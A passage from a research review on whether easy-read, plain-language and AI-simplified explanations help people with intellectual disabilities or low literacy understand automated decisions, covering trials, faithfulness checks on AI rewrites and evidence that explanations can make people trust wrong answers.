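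Half the people with each version also had help from someone following a script. The helper summarised the leaflet, went through it page by page, pointing to words and pictures, gave an example question about it, and used the leaflet to predict what might happen in an imagined situation. Everyone then answered eight questions. The first was "What foods give you energy?", and the last asked what someone with a broken arm should eat, an answer the participant had to work out. The table shows the average score out of 28 for each group of 15.

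| Wording | With help | Without help |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.8 | 14.1 |
| Complex | 12.9 | 14.7 |

Neither simple wording nor help made a significant difference overall. People who read the simple version scored 1.7 points higher on average (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 4.3), and people who had help scored 0.4 points higher (−2.2 to 3.1). Both results are consistent with a small harm, no effect or a useful benefit.

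A trial this small could easily have missed a real improvement. Buell and colleagues chose its size after two pilots suggested a very large effect (an *f* of 0.56, where 0.40 counts as large). Scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so with 30 people reading each version, the trial had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was about 3.6 points or more. If simple wording really improves scores by 1.7 points, a trial of this size would detect the improvement about one time in four. Researchers would need roughly 280 participants in total to have a four-in-five chance.

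One difference became significant when the researchers adjusted for vocabulary size. Among people who had help, those with the simple version did better than those with the complex one (p = 0.011). The raw gap was 3.9 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations. This is plausible, because a spoken explanation of a difficult text gives the reader even more to take in. But this was a follow-up comparison after the main tests had found nothing significant, and the pattern was not significant when they adjusted for reading ability instead, so it should be tested in a separate trial before anyone relies on it.

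Participants' vocabulary mattered much more than anything the researchers changed. It accounted for 47% of the variation in scores, and reading comprehension, which overlaps with it, accounted for 34%. The questions required people to remember what they had read, so some low scores may reflect poor memory. The researcher who tested the participants also knew which group each was in, which could have influenced the scoring.

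### What the reviews found

*The Evidence for Easy-Read for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Sutherland and Isherwood, 2016) searched nine databases and found only 11 publications that had tried to evaluate easy-read materials. Their methods varied too much for the results to be compared directly. The findings on whether illustrations improved understanding were mixed. Photographs and drawings generally seemed helpful but could confuse people, and abstract symbols worked better for readers who already knew them.

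*Easy read and accessible information for people with intellectual disabilities* (Chinn and Homeyard, 2016) covers a wider range of evidence, with 42 papers. Clinicians who described their own materials were overwhelmingly positive about them. People with intellectual disabilities who assessed materials made by others often appreciated the effort, but they also found ambiguous pictures and too much information. Some texts were hard even for competent readers.

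The least encouraging evidence in that review came from seven experiments that compared how well people understood adapted and ordinary material. Only one found an advantage for the adapted version. One of the other six studied information about consenting to take part in research. People with better reading or thinking skills tended to do better, but adapting the text generally did not help those who struggled most.

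The one positive result came from an experiment by Jones and colleagues with 19 adults. The experiment added symbols above the words of a simple text rather than simplifying the wording. According to Kooijmans, weaker readers and people who already knew the symbols gained the most.

Wilson and colleagues searched for studies published from 2006 to October 2024. Of the 29 they found, 26 came from the UK, and the median study included seven people with intellectual disabilities. Only four were experiments that tested what people learned. One was the trial by Buell and colleagues, and each of the other three had a more positive result with a serious weakness:

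- In a pilot by Dam and colleagues, people who had help with an easy-read text answered every question correctly, but nobody had checked what they knew beforehand.
- Rowlands studied individual cases and found that people answered more questions correctly after using easy read alone, and did better still with help. In 17% of cases, however, help lowered the score.
- In a randomised study from 2018, knowledge improved and the gain lasted six months, but supporters were present during and after the sessions and may have caused it.

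Wilson and colleagues conclude that none of the studies showed a significant gain in knowledge, or a change in behaviour, that was directly due to easy read. The reviews include some of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They also mostly show that good evidence is lacking, not that easy read fails. The small German reading experiment is somewhat encouraging, because readers scored better on the quiz with professional simplifications than with the originals.

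Researchers at the University of New South Wales designed a study of how the presentation of easy-read documents affects learning. *Participant Information Statement and Consent Form* (Lee, 2023) describes two one-hour sessions, a week apart, in which adults with intellectual disabilities read about health topics and answer questions about the topics and how they read. Asking people how they read could help explain wrong answers. But the study excludes anyone who needs another person's support to read simple English, which rules out many of the people who most need accessible documents.

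### Do pictures help?

Kooijmans and co-workers combined the results of eight experiments on adults with reading difficulties. Each compared an easy text with pictures to an equally easy text without them. The table gives the average effect of the pictures in standard deviations. A positive number means people understood more with pictures.

| Readers | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
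|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 0.14 | −0.09 to 0.36 |
| People with aphasia | 4 | 0.15 | −0.11 to 0.42 |
| People with intellectual disabilities | 3 | −0.16 | −0.57 to 0.25 |
| People with low literacy | 1 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.72 |

The overall effect was not significant, and would equal about 0.7 points on the 28-point test that Buell and colleagues used. Further analysis suggested that pictures are unlikely to help or harm people with aphasia or intellectual disabilities by more than half a standard deviation, but they could still have a smaller effect in either direction.

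The result for low literacy is only just significant and comes from an experiment by Mansoor and Dowse on medicine labels and leaflets, with 60 patients who spoke English as a second language. Mansoor and Dowse designed their own symbols and tested them with potential readers, which nobody did in the other seven studies. Some of the other researchers took pictures from Google Images, and one team illustrated only the multiple-choice answers, not the text. However, Kooijmans rated Mansoor and Dowse's study as having a high risk of bias, and the differences between the three groups of readers were not significant. The analysis is decent evidence that adding whatever pictures are available does little for these readers, but much weaker evidence against pictures that a designer has tested with them.

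Pictures seem to help students in general. *Do You Get the Picture?* (Guo et al., 2020) combined 39 experiments and found an average gain in reading comprehension of 0.39 standard deviations. But in *Symbolated texts as an assistive technology*, for example, participants did worse when symbols accompanied the text. Kooijmans suggests that having to connect each picture to the words may overload people who can hold only a little in mind at once. This could explain the contrast, but the combined experiments can't confirm it.

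Unlike a SHAP chart, the pictures in these experiments mostly illustrated what the words already stated, so the jaundice study is better evidence on AI explanations.

### Plain language for general readers

A much larger trial suggests that easier words and shorter sentences are not enough even for general readers. *The Readability Study* (Mac, Ayre and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 2,235 Australian adults to read about sciatica and knee arthritis at one of four levels of difficulty, from US grade 8 (roughly age 13 to 14) to grade 14 (university). The researchers shortened sentences and replaced long words, but kept the content, length and tone the same, added no pictures and barely changed the layout.

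From the easiest version to the hardest, average knowledge scores were 9.0, 9.1, 8.9 and 9.1 out of 14. The trial was big enough to detect a small effect, so chance probably doesn't explain why it found none. People also rated all four versions about equally easy to read and equally trustworthy.

About 28% of participants had low health literacy, meaning they made more than one mistake on four questions about a made-up medicine label. They scored about two points lower than people who made no mistakes, and the easier versions did not narrow the gap. But probably few participants had serious difficulty reading, since all of them took part online and in English, and only 33 had no school or other qualification. The easiest version was also much harder than good easy read. The trial therefore does not show whether people who read at a seven-year-old's level would benefit from a text written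 for them.

Mac and colleagues point to convincing evidence that clear wording, structure and design together improve understanding and health-related skills. Most earlier trials changed several of these at once, so it was hard to tell which change had helped. The evidence for combining them fits the international plain-language standard, in which only a small share of the advice concerns word choice. It also suggests that an organisation can't make an AI explanation clear just by lowering its readability score.

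Pictures may also help. Kooijmans cites a review by Schubbe and colleagues in which pictures significantly improved both understanding and memory of health information among people with lower health literacy. The reviewed studies defined lower health literacy in many ways and did not appear to include people with clinical reading impairments, so the review offers little evidence on whether pictures help people with aphasia or intellectual disability.

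Some organisations now write easy read for people with low literacy as well. Bruce, Cranney and colleagues (2026), in *It simplified it and made it seem less scary*, evaluated five fact sheets and a video from an Australian cancer charity. They report that about 20,000 people with low literacy are diagnosed with cancer in Australia each year. As the remark in their title suggests, easy read may also make a letter less frightening and so more likely to be read, even if it does not improve tested understanding.

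### Asking people to say it back

Consenting to medical treatment resembles receiving an AI explanation, because in both cases the person has to use new information to make a decision. *Exploring the Barriers and Enablers for the Equitable and Accessible Informed Healthcare* (Dunn, Strnadová and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 23 studies of consent by people with intellectual disabilities. A lack of accessible information was one major barrier, but so were health professionals' attitudes and lack of training, so how information is presented is only part of the problem. The review excluded studies that focused on how much people understood, so it can't show how much simpler information would help.

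Asking people to explain information in their own words can teach them as well as test them. For example, a nurse explains a treatment, asks the patient to describe it, explains again whatever the patient got wrong, and repeats this until the patient describes it correctly.

If an official asked the woman with the benefit letter what "assessed earnings" meant, and she described her take-home pay, the official could correct her immediately, which isn't possible with a posted letter. Asking people to explain terms in this way would probably work less well for those with aphasia or dementia.

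Buell and colleagues based their helper's script on reciprocal reading, a method built on summarising, clarifying, asking questions and predicting. They cite a study by Alfassi and colleagues in which repeated, shared dialogue of this kind improved reading comprehension in adults with intellectual disabilities. In Buell and colleagues' own trial, the helper did most of the talking in a single session, and participants were mainly passive. That may be why the help made so little difference, although the trial did not test a more active version.

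In 16 of the studies that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, people with intellectual disabilities considered a supporter helpful, and in three they said that an easy-read document was not enough without one. But supporters can distort the message. Chinn and Homeyard describe some who used health materials to press for approved behaviour instead of setting out the choices, or who avoided parts they found upsetting. An official explaining their own office's decision could have a similar reason to skip the paragraph about appeals.

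### Why simple words can leave an idea hard

Simpler wording can leave a reader with the same inferences to make. Suppose a bank tells the refused applicant, "The computer looked at people like you. Many of them did not pay us back." A readability formula would rate this as very easy, but he still has to realise that the bank is predicting his behaviour from other people's, that the prediction may be wrong, and that nobody is accusing him of missing a payment.

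Research on reading supports this distinction between words and ideas. *Cross-Representational Signaling and Cohesion Support Inferential Comprehension of Text–Picture Documents* describes an earlier study of young adults in which vocabulary and verbal reasoning predicted how well they understood illustrated documents, but skill at decoding words did not. Reading a letter aloud spares the listener from decoding the words, but the listener still has to reason about what they mean.

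Some easy-read practices may make the reasoning in a text harder to follow. Buell and colleagues cite two experiments by Fajardo and colleagues with readers who had intellectual disabilities. In one, familiar linking words helped people draw conclusions from a text, but more common vocabulary had no significant effect. In the other, people understood less when a text repeated the same nouns and verbs, although the UK health department advises writers in its guidelines that "repetition is better than variety".

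Writers who put one idea in each sentence can easily lose the words that link those ideas. "We counted £900 in wages. Your payment is lower" is simpler than "Your payment is lower because we counted £900 in wages", but the reader has to infer that the wages lowered the payment. Terras, Jarrett and McGregor (2021) warn in *The Importance of Accessible Information in Promoting the Inclusion of People* that simplified text may also lose necessary detail and create misunderstanding.

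It may work better to change what the reader has to do with the explanation. The benefits office could write, "We think you earned £400 at Green's Bakery in May. Is this wrong? Call us." This includes a number, which easy-read rules discourage, but it gives the woman a fact she can check against her own life. She doesn't need to understand how the system works or imagine what would have happened if she had earned less.

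Most of these findings probably apply to AI explanations too, though the size of the effects will probably differ. If people struggle to work out which foods suit someone with a broken arm, they will probably struggle with a counterfactual, which also requires reasoning about an imagined case. Vocabulary should also matter, since terms like "risk score" are unfamiliar to most people. The results on motivation are harder to apply. Someone whose rent depends on a letter will try harder to understand it than a volunteer reading about healthy food, but may also be too anxious to take it in.

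### The case from rights and inclusion

The case for easy read rests on rights as well as test scores. Terras and colleagues explain that the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities treats clear information in suitable formats as a key part of independence. On this view, an office that sends someone a letter they cannot read excludes them from a decision about their own life, and it would be wrong to wait for a large trial before trying to include them. Weak evidence that easy read helps is also a poor reason to go back to the standard letter, which nobody has shown to be better.

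Making accessible documents can itself benefit people with intellectual disabilities. Chinn and Homeyard report that those who wrote or checked such materials described gaining a role, social ties and self-esteem. Wilson and colleagues found no experiments showing that this involvement improves the documents, but they still consider it morally necessary.

The right to accessible information does not define what counts as accessible. Unlike a Braille letter, which gives a blind reader the same words as everyone else, an easy-read letter changes the words and usually removes some of the content, so someone has to check that it still informs the reader. Without that check, an office could send an easy-read sheet and record that it had met its duty even though the reader was no better informed. Buell and colleagues share another researcher's worry that such documents may be no more than "a cosmetic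 device".

Terras and colleagues favour treating accessible information as a process that includes conversation and support. They interviewed ten people with intellectual disabilities and ten carers in Scotland, and ran group discussions with 35 clinicians. One person had received information about bowel screening as an easy-read document, a DVD and a presentation, and preferred the presentation because "they showed you the things how it happened". Another called one resource "childish". A third disliked getting hospital letters and handed them straight to their spouse. An easy-read letter might persuade that person to open the next one, but they may still want their spouse to explain it.

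## Can AI adapt an explanation to each reader without distorting it?

AI can make difficult texts somewhat easier for general readers. But researchers have not shown that it can adapt an explanation of an AI decision for people with low literacy or cognitive disabilities without losing facts they need.

No benefits office can afford to have staff write a separate letter for every claimant, but a language model could adapt one explanation for each reader by shortening it, reading it aloud, illustrating it or answering questions about it. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "Explanatory AI". It would tell people why an output makes sense, in terms that suit their background, rather than show how the algorithm reached it, as a SHAP chart does. The proposal draws on theories of explanation and on interviews with six AI experts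 and six nursing staff in German home care. It consists of design principles and mock-ups, so it is not evidence that the approach improves understanding.

Meske and colleagues would, where appropriate, put "contextual plausibility" ahead of exhaustive detail about the algorithm. That may suit a nurse, who can check a recommendation against the patient in front of her. It is riskier for a refused loan applicant. If the bank's model lowered his score because of his postcode, a language model given only information about his debts could write a plausible letter attributing the refusal to debt. Meske and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such explanations faithful is an open problem.

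Public bodies already use AI to write easy read documents. Swindon Borough Council in England has a tool called Simply Readable, in which one model summarises a document and another draws the pictures. Local volunteers with learning disabilities helped develop it, according to Socitm's *Easy Read AI solution*. Coram (2025) reports that converting a document of five to ten pages used to cost more than £600, and the Local Government Association's *Swindon Borough Council* puts the new cost at about 1p a page. The 1p figure presumably leaves out the time staff spend checking the result.

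### Trials with general readers

The largest trial comes from Google. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 4,563 adults, recruited through a survey platform, to read original texts, versions simplified by Google's Gemini model, or both. The 31 short texts covered six subjects, including medical research, personal finance and legal documents such as leases. Participants answered two multiple-choice questions about each text, with five options per question.

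People answered 48.2% of the questions correctly after reading the simplified versions, compared with 44.3% after reading the originals, a gain of 3.9 percentage points. The gain was 14.6 points for medical research but only 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for law, the subjects closest to a loan or benefit letter. The overall gain was about the same when participants could not look back at the text.

Simplification also made people more confident and the task feel easier. Confidence rose significantly even in biology and literature, where, judging by the published averages, accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor substitute for testing understanding.

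The trial provides little evidence about people who read with difficulty. It excluded anyone who did not use English as a main language, and only about 3% of participants either had not finished high school or declined to give their education level. The rewrites were also far from easy read. One kept the term "immunomodulatory factors" and added a definition.

The effect was bigger for hospital letters, but the evidence is weaker. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* describes two experiments, one with 341 adults recruited online and one with 791 medical and nursing students. In the first, the median comprehension score was 4 with a GPT-4 letter and 2 with a conventional letter. In the second, the medians were 4 and 3. The researchers assigned letters by whether a person's age was odd or even, which is not true randomisation.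 They also asked GPT-4 for a letter designed for accessibility, so its organisation may have helped as much as its wording.

AI does not write simply unless someone asks it to. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Dysphonia Patient Education*, ChatGPT's answers about a voice disorder averaged above US grade 13, or university level. Asking for simpler language may not lower the reading level much. *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language* found that patients preferred the rewritten letters, but only one readability formula showed a significant improvement, probably because the added explanations made the sentences longer.

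### People with intellectual disabilities as readers and judges

The most encouraging results for people with intellectual disabilities come from a very small American study. *MTCAI* (2026) evaluated a tool that rewrites doctors' reports for people who read below third-grade level, roughly age eight. Five adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities compared the original reports with the simplified versions, and all five preferred the simplified ones. According to CIDI's *Minimized Text Complexity AI*, a page from the Georgia Tech centre that built the tool, all five also made correct statements about their medicines and the doctor's instructions, and felt they could read the summary without help.

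These are the right things to test, and the results justify a larger trial. But CIDI gave people the original report first and the summary second, so some of the improvement could come from getting the same information twice. According to the project's poster, *AI Summaries of Medical Reports for Patients with IDD*, participants also had to be able to read at some level and communicate their preferences.

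Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization for Personalizing German Automatic Text Simplifications*, tried to train models on readers' own preferences. Fifteen people with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities chose, from pairs of AI-written simplifications of news sentences, the one they understood better. Four experts in simplified language judged the same pairs.

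To check consistency, the researchers showed some pairs twice. They used a scale where 1 means making the same choice every time and 0 means repeating a choice no more often than chance. Of the ten participants with intellectual disabilities who had usable results, seven scored below 0.1 and the best scored 0.30, while the experts scored between 0.38 and 0.76. The texts were placed at random, yet the participants with intellectual disabilities chose the left-hand one only 37% of the time, so some probably chose by position. However, the researchers had picked pairs in which both versions were good, and people may reasonably waver between two sentences they find equally clear.

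Inconsistent choices are hard to learn from. When Gao and colleagues tested the trained models on choices held back from training, the models matched the participants' preferences 44% to 52% of the time, no better than chance, and the experts' preferences about 61% of the time. All six trained models scored better on a readability formula than before, but the meaning of their output was further from that of professional simplifications. The measure of meaning was automatic and fairly crude, but the pattern suggests that training a model to please readers can make its output less accurate.

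The participants could not have prevented this, because they never saw the original sentences and so judged only how easy the texts were. The researchers had good reason to leave the originals out, since a hard text beside two easier ones would have made the task more tiring.

In a German reading experiment by Säuberli and colleagues, the simplification software, an older type of model, dropped or changed so much information that 9 of the 48 questions could no longer be answered from the text. The researchers excluded those questions to keep the comparison fair, so the published scores don't reflect that loss. Current models are much better, but AI-written plain-language documents still "don't always make sense", according to Šveřepa and El Amrani in *We want to understand the world we live in*. They also point out that easy-to-read work has given jobs to people with intellectual disabilities,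 and cheap automatic rewriting could threaten those jobs.

According to *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025), image generators tend to produce pictures that are attractive rather than clear, and the pictures can be cluttered or fail to match the text. For the study, researchers generated 4,000 images for 400 simplified texts. A common automatic score for how well a picture fits its text agreed only weakly with people's judgments, so an organisation can't safely leave the choice of pictures to software.

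### Two places where the truth can get lost

An adapted explanation can be wrong because the rewriting introduced an error, or because the original explanation was already wrong about what the model did, in which case even a faithful rewrite repeats the error.

Explanations can misstate the model because many don't come directly from it. Developers often build a second, simpler model that imitates a complex one and explain that instead, as Ma (2024) describes in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. If the imitation relies on income where the real model relies on postcode, the explanation will name the wrong reason. The bank can check by comparing the two models' outputs on applicants similar to this one, or by changing the income and seeing whether the real model's output changes. It could also use a model simple enough to explain directly. The applicant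 can't do any of these things, and neither can a language model that sees only the finished explanation.

To check a rewrite, someone has to compare it with the original claim by claim. Guidroz and colleagues had Gemini do this. It split the original into claims, looked for each one in the rewrite, and listed anything in the rewrite that wasn't in the original. It gave each error a penalty: 4 points for adding something false, 2 for dropping a whole claim, and 1 for making a claim less specific. Over 824 rounds, the researchers used these penalties and a readability score to improve the instructions they gave the model.

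Those penalties make sense for a science article but not for a decision letter. Changing "your income of £18,000" to "your low income" only makes the claim less specific, so the penalty would be one point, but the applicant needs the exact figure to notice a mistake. The final score was readability minus errors, so better readability could also offset lost facts. Gemini both wrote and checked the text, so the check may have missed the same kinds of errors that Gemini missed when writing.

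One of the trial's showcase texts contains an error of this kind. The original describes a lung disease as "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often, but the rewrite describes it as "becoming more common". Readers of this rewrite did 38 percentage points better on a question about the disease's effects, the biggest improvement in the trial, so a rewrite can improve understanding and still contain a false statement.

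Human experts catch some of these errors. In Mass General Brigham's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy*, two specialists independently checked AI-simplified versions of 500 brain and spine scan reports for omissions, inventions and imprecise statements. Such checks are feasible for a study or a standard leaflet, but much harder if the model writes a different version for every reader, because experts can't check a version in advance if it is only written when the reader asks for it.

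### One loan refusal in three versions

The applicant from the SHAP example shows what simplification can remove. Suppose that the bank refuses anyone whose risk of not repaying is above 30%. The figures and all three versions are invented. A technical statement might be:

> The predicted risk of default is 70%, with a likely range of 60–80%. The average is 20%, and the refusal limit is 30%. An annual income of £18,000 adds 35 percentage points to the predicted risk, debts of £9,000 add 25, and 10 years at the address subtract 10.

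In plain language:

> We refused your loan because our computer system estimated a high risk that you would not repay it. The main reason was your income, which we have as £18,000 a year. Your debts of £9,000 also counted against you. Your ten years at the same address helped, but not enough. The estimate is not certain. If any of these facts is wrong, you can call us and we will look again.

In easy read, as a writer in a hurry might produce it:

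> You asked us for a loan.
>
> We said no.
>
> A computer helped us decide.
>
> You do not earn enough money.
>
> You also owe money.
>
> You can ask us to look again.

| Information | Technical | Plain language | Easy read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative weights | Exact points | Income named as the main reason | Gone |
| Combined effect of income and debts | Hidden in the points | Gone | Gone |
| Uncertainty | A range | "Not certain" | Gone |
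| What counted in his favour | Included | Included | Gone |
| Income on file | £18,000 | £18,000 | Gone |
| How to contest | Missing | Included | Included, but no reason to do so |

Now suppose the bank's income figure is out of date and he really earns £31,000, about the same as the average applicant. He could spot the error in the technical statement if he could find the figure among the others, and he could spot it fairly easily in the plain-language letter. The easy-read version gives him no figure to compare with his payslip. He may well believe that he doesn't earn enough, because people with modest incomes often hear that.

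The technical statement could mislead him in another way. Suppose that low income alone adds 25 points to his risk, debts alone add 15, and having both adds another 20, because debts are harder to repay on a low income. SHAP splits those 20 points equally, so it attributes 35 points to income and 25 to debts. Correcting his income would remove its own 25 points and all 20 of the shared points, leaving a risk of 25%, and the bank would approve the loan. But if he subtracts only the 35 points attributed to income, he gets a risk of 35% and may conclude that the bank would refuse him anyway.

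The uncertainty range doesn't help him either. It measures the model's uncertainty assuming £18,000 is correct, so it can't show him that the figure is wrong. Because even the bottom of the range is twice the bank's limit, it may make the refusal look more reliable than it is.

The easy-read version could leave out the weights and the range and still protect him if it included a question like the one about the bakery wages: "We think you earn £1,500 a month. Is this wrong?" The bank should then rerun the model to see whether the correction changes the result, rather than leaving the applicant to work it out. A bank that uses AI to write its letters could require every version to include the recorded facts and how to contest them, and let the AI adapt only the rest.

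### Layers, questions and group discussion

Another way to avoid losing information is to put the main reason first and let people ask for more. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues tested this in *Better Together* (2024) with 43 people in Austria who had little or no technical knowledge of AI. Twelve worked alone and 31 in eight groups. They learned about a real system that was designed to score jobseekers' chances of finding work but was never put into use.

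The explanation consisted of 36 paper cards, each with a question such as "Who operates the system?" and a short answer. The cards covered the system's data, workings, use and context, at three levels of detail. Participants started with four basic cards and could ask for the rest. They then answered four questions about Harald, an invented jobseeker, including whether he could correct his data and whether he could appeal.

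People working alone averaged 3.2 correct answers out of four, compared with 2.2 for people in groups. Those working alone often calculated Harald's exact score, which no group did. But 11 of the 12 people working alone had degrees, compared with about half of the group members, and they had 20 minutes for the questions instead of 15, so the comparison doesn't show that discussion harms understanding. All five people in the most successful group, colleagues at a job-training service who already knew each other, got everything right.

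The people such a system would score did worst. The eight members of the two jobseeker groups averaged 1.5, slightly below the 1.7 expected from guessing. One said, "I'm too stupid for that." Another compared the cards to letters from a court, in which she understood every word but not the context. These groups were small and their members had not necessarily struggled with reading before, but having 36 cards to choose from clearly didn't help them enough.

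Layers can also contradict each other. The basic card gave simplified weights, and the real ones appeared only at a deeper level. One group of well-educated participants found both, couldn't see why they differed, and gave up on the calculation. A simplified layer should at least include a note that the numbers are rounded.

Groups did have advantages. Members explained cards to each other, passed numerical ones to whoever was good at maths, and noticed unfairness by comparing two example jobseekers. People who worked alone often missed this exchange. For a benefit claimant, the nearest equivalent might be an advice session with a trusted supporter, or a self-advocacy group discussing a proposed system before the office buys it. Schmude and colleagues did not study either arrangement with people who have cognitive disabilities.

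A chatbot gives readers the same freedom to ask questions without needing 36 cards. In *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"*, neurodivergent authors describe how they use generative AI. One used it to get through a "wall of text" full of legal jargon, and several valued being able to discuss a text with it as well as get a summary. But an author with ADHD often gave up when the chatbot needed too many instructions, and another lost track of the task while checking its wrong answers. These are experienced users, so beginners will probably find both problems harder.

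Each chatbot answer is also a new rewrite that nobody has checked. If the applicant asks, "Would you say yes if I paid off my credit card?", a language model without access to the bank's system can only guess. A safer design would have the language model match his question to an answer that staff have approved, or run the bank's system to find out, and pass him to a person when it can do neither.

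### Finding the right level without profiling people

To adapt an explanation, a system needs to know something about its reader. Gao and colleagues reject building profiles of people with intellectual disabilities, which they describe as unethical and, in many places, illegal. They adapted their models to the group instead. But one setting for the whole group can't suit everyone, since people with the same diagnosis read at very different levels. The ethical objection is also much weaker when someone asks for letters in spoken form and the office keeps a record of the request.

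Guessing a person's reading level from their behaviour would be intrusive and could easily be wrong. In the experiment by Säuberli and colleagues, participants with intellectual disabilities had a higher average reading speed than the comparison group (203 words per minute against 168) because some of them skipped the text. Software that judged ability by speed would have given the hardest version to the people who skipped the text.

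The simplest alternative is to let readers choose. Guidroz and colleagues suggest that people could highlight a difficult passage and get a simpler version beside the original. Readers could then check one against the other, but they would have to know that they need help, and many people with limited literacy describe themselves as good readers. An office would do better to send everyone the plain-language version with large buttons for "shorter", "read it to me" and "talk to a person", so that nobody has to declare a disability or write instructions for a chatbot.

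The office could also ask everyone one question about the letter, such as what income it has on file, and offer more help to those who answer wrongly. This tests whether people understood the most important fact, and the office can present it as a check on its own writing. The office would need to store only the format a person wants, not a diagnosis or a reading score. A bank should also keep that preference out of its lending model, which might otherwise learn to treat a request for easy read as a sign of risk.

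## Can explanations make people trust wrong answers?

Explanations can make people trust wrong answers, especially when the reasons sound plausible and are hard to check. Researchers call accepting an AI system's wrong output overreliance, and rejecting a right one underreliance. People avoid both by telling right outputs from wrong ones and acting on the difference, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance. Most of the evidence comes from paid online participants who read well, so applying it to people with low literacy or cognitive disabilities takes some guesswork.

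### Why a wrong reason can persuade

Suppose the benefits office writes to the woman, "Your payment is lower because your wages went up in May." This sounds as if someone has looked into her case. If the wages were somebody else's, both the reason and the decision are wrong, but she would have to check her payslips to find out, and it is easier to believe the letter.

People may also find an explanation reassuring whatever it says. Afroogh and colleagues quote earlier research according to which people take explanations as "a general signal of competence" instead of judging each one on its content. They also describe a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent reasons from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations, so the problem also occurs outside online quizzes. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer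 explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

An organisation might not notice the problem, because explanations can lead people to accept more correct advice without helping them reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

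Suppose those rates applied to a system that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. With explanations, people would accept about 42 more correct outputs and override about two fewer wrong ones. Overall accuracy would improve, but the explanations would not help the 100 people with wrong outputs, who are the ones who need protecting.

### Changing a right answer to a wrong one

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 283 people recruited through Prolific. Each person looked at the records of 15 university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI system's suggestion and made a final choice. The system was right about 11 of the 15 students.

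Of these participants, 72 saw only the suggestion. The rest also saw which facts had influenced it, as coloured highlighting in the student's record (74 people), a bar chart (63) or a written text (74). ChatGPT wrote the texts from the feature attributions and added explanations that the attributions did not contain. In one text, it wrote that the unemployment rate when a student enrolled suggested a stable economy, which might have helped the student find part-time work.

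The table shows how often people who read the texts switched to the system's answer when it contradicted their first choice.

| Experience with AI | Switched when the system was wrong | Switched when the system was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Some | 36.9% | 51.1% |

People without AI experience gave up correct answers almost as often as incorrect ones. They found the texts very persuasive, but the texts gave them almost no help in deciding when to change their answers.

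The gap between 73.3% and 36.9% is less certain than it looks, because Spillner and colleagues did not test this difference or report how many of the 74 people had no AI experience. Each person also saw only four wrong suggestions, some of which matched their own first choice, so the 73.3% may be based on fairly few decisions.

In a test that combined right and wrong suggestions, written reasons increased switching less among people with AI experience (odds ratio 0.28, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.88). That interval is wide, and this was one of several interactions the researchers examined after abandoning their original analysis. The experiment is reasonable evidence that written reasons sway inexperienced people more, but it gives a poor estimate of how much more.

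Across all the formats, people with AI experience switched to a wrong answer 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for people without it. But when they saw a bar chart, those with experience switched 59.0% of the time, their highest rate for any format.

Many participants can't have read the explanations closely. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling people which option to choose, and 87% of those shown it didn't follow the instruction. The system agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Still, the result raises the possibility that explanations persuade people partly just by being there.

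These participants were 28 years old on average, and more than a third were students, so even those without AI experience don't represent people with low literacy well. But the health workers in the jaundice study also trusted the app more after seeing pictures they misunderstood.

### Misleading reasons, schooling and age

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan measured how much people trusted wrong answers that came with misleading reasons. Their 205 participants, from a US university and a crowdwork site, each saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI system's answer and explanation; 10 of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and indicated what that trust was based on.

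In about 65% of the ratings, people said they had relied on the explanation. In those ratings, their average trust was nearly the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59). When they relied on their own knowledge, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. The gap across all the ratings was about 0.4 points, so trust was nearly equal only when people relied on the explanation.

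On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 against 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more, by 0.2 points. This is consistent with people needing some knowledge of a subject to recognize a bad reason.

The table gives average trust by schooling and age, across all the ratings.

| Group | People | Wrong answers | Right answers | Difference |
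|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 38 | 4.37 | 4.63 | 0.26 |
| Some college or associate degree | 73 | 4.54 | 4.73 | 0.19 |
| Bachelor's degree | 52 | 4.38 | 4.94 | 0.56 |
| Master's degree | 35 | 4.38 | 4.97 | 0.59 |
| Doctoral or professional degree | 7 | 4.34 | 4.85 | 0.51 |
| Aged 18–24 | 84 | 4.49 | 4.63 | 0.14 |
| Aged 25–34 | 39 | 4.42 | 4.93 | 0.51 |
| Aged 35–44 | 30 | 4.09 | 4.57 | 0.48 |
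| Aged 45–54 | 25 | 4.49 | 5.09 | 0.60 |
| Aged 55–64 | 22 | 4.75 | 5.32 | 0.57 |
| Aged 65 or over | 5 | 3.87 | 4.94 | 1.07 |

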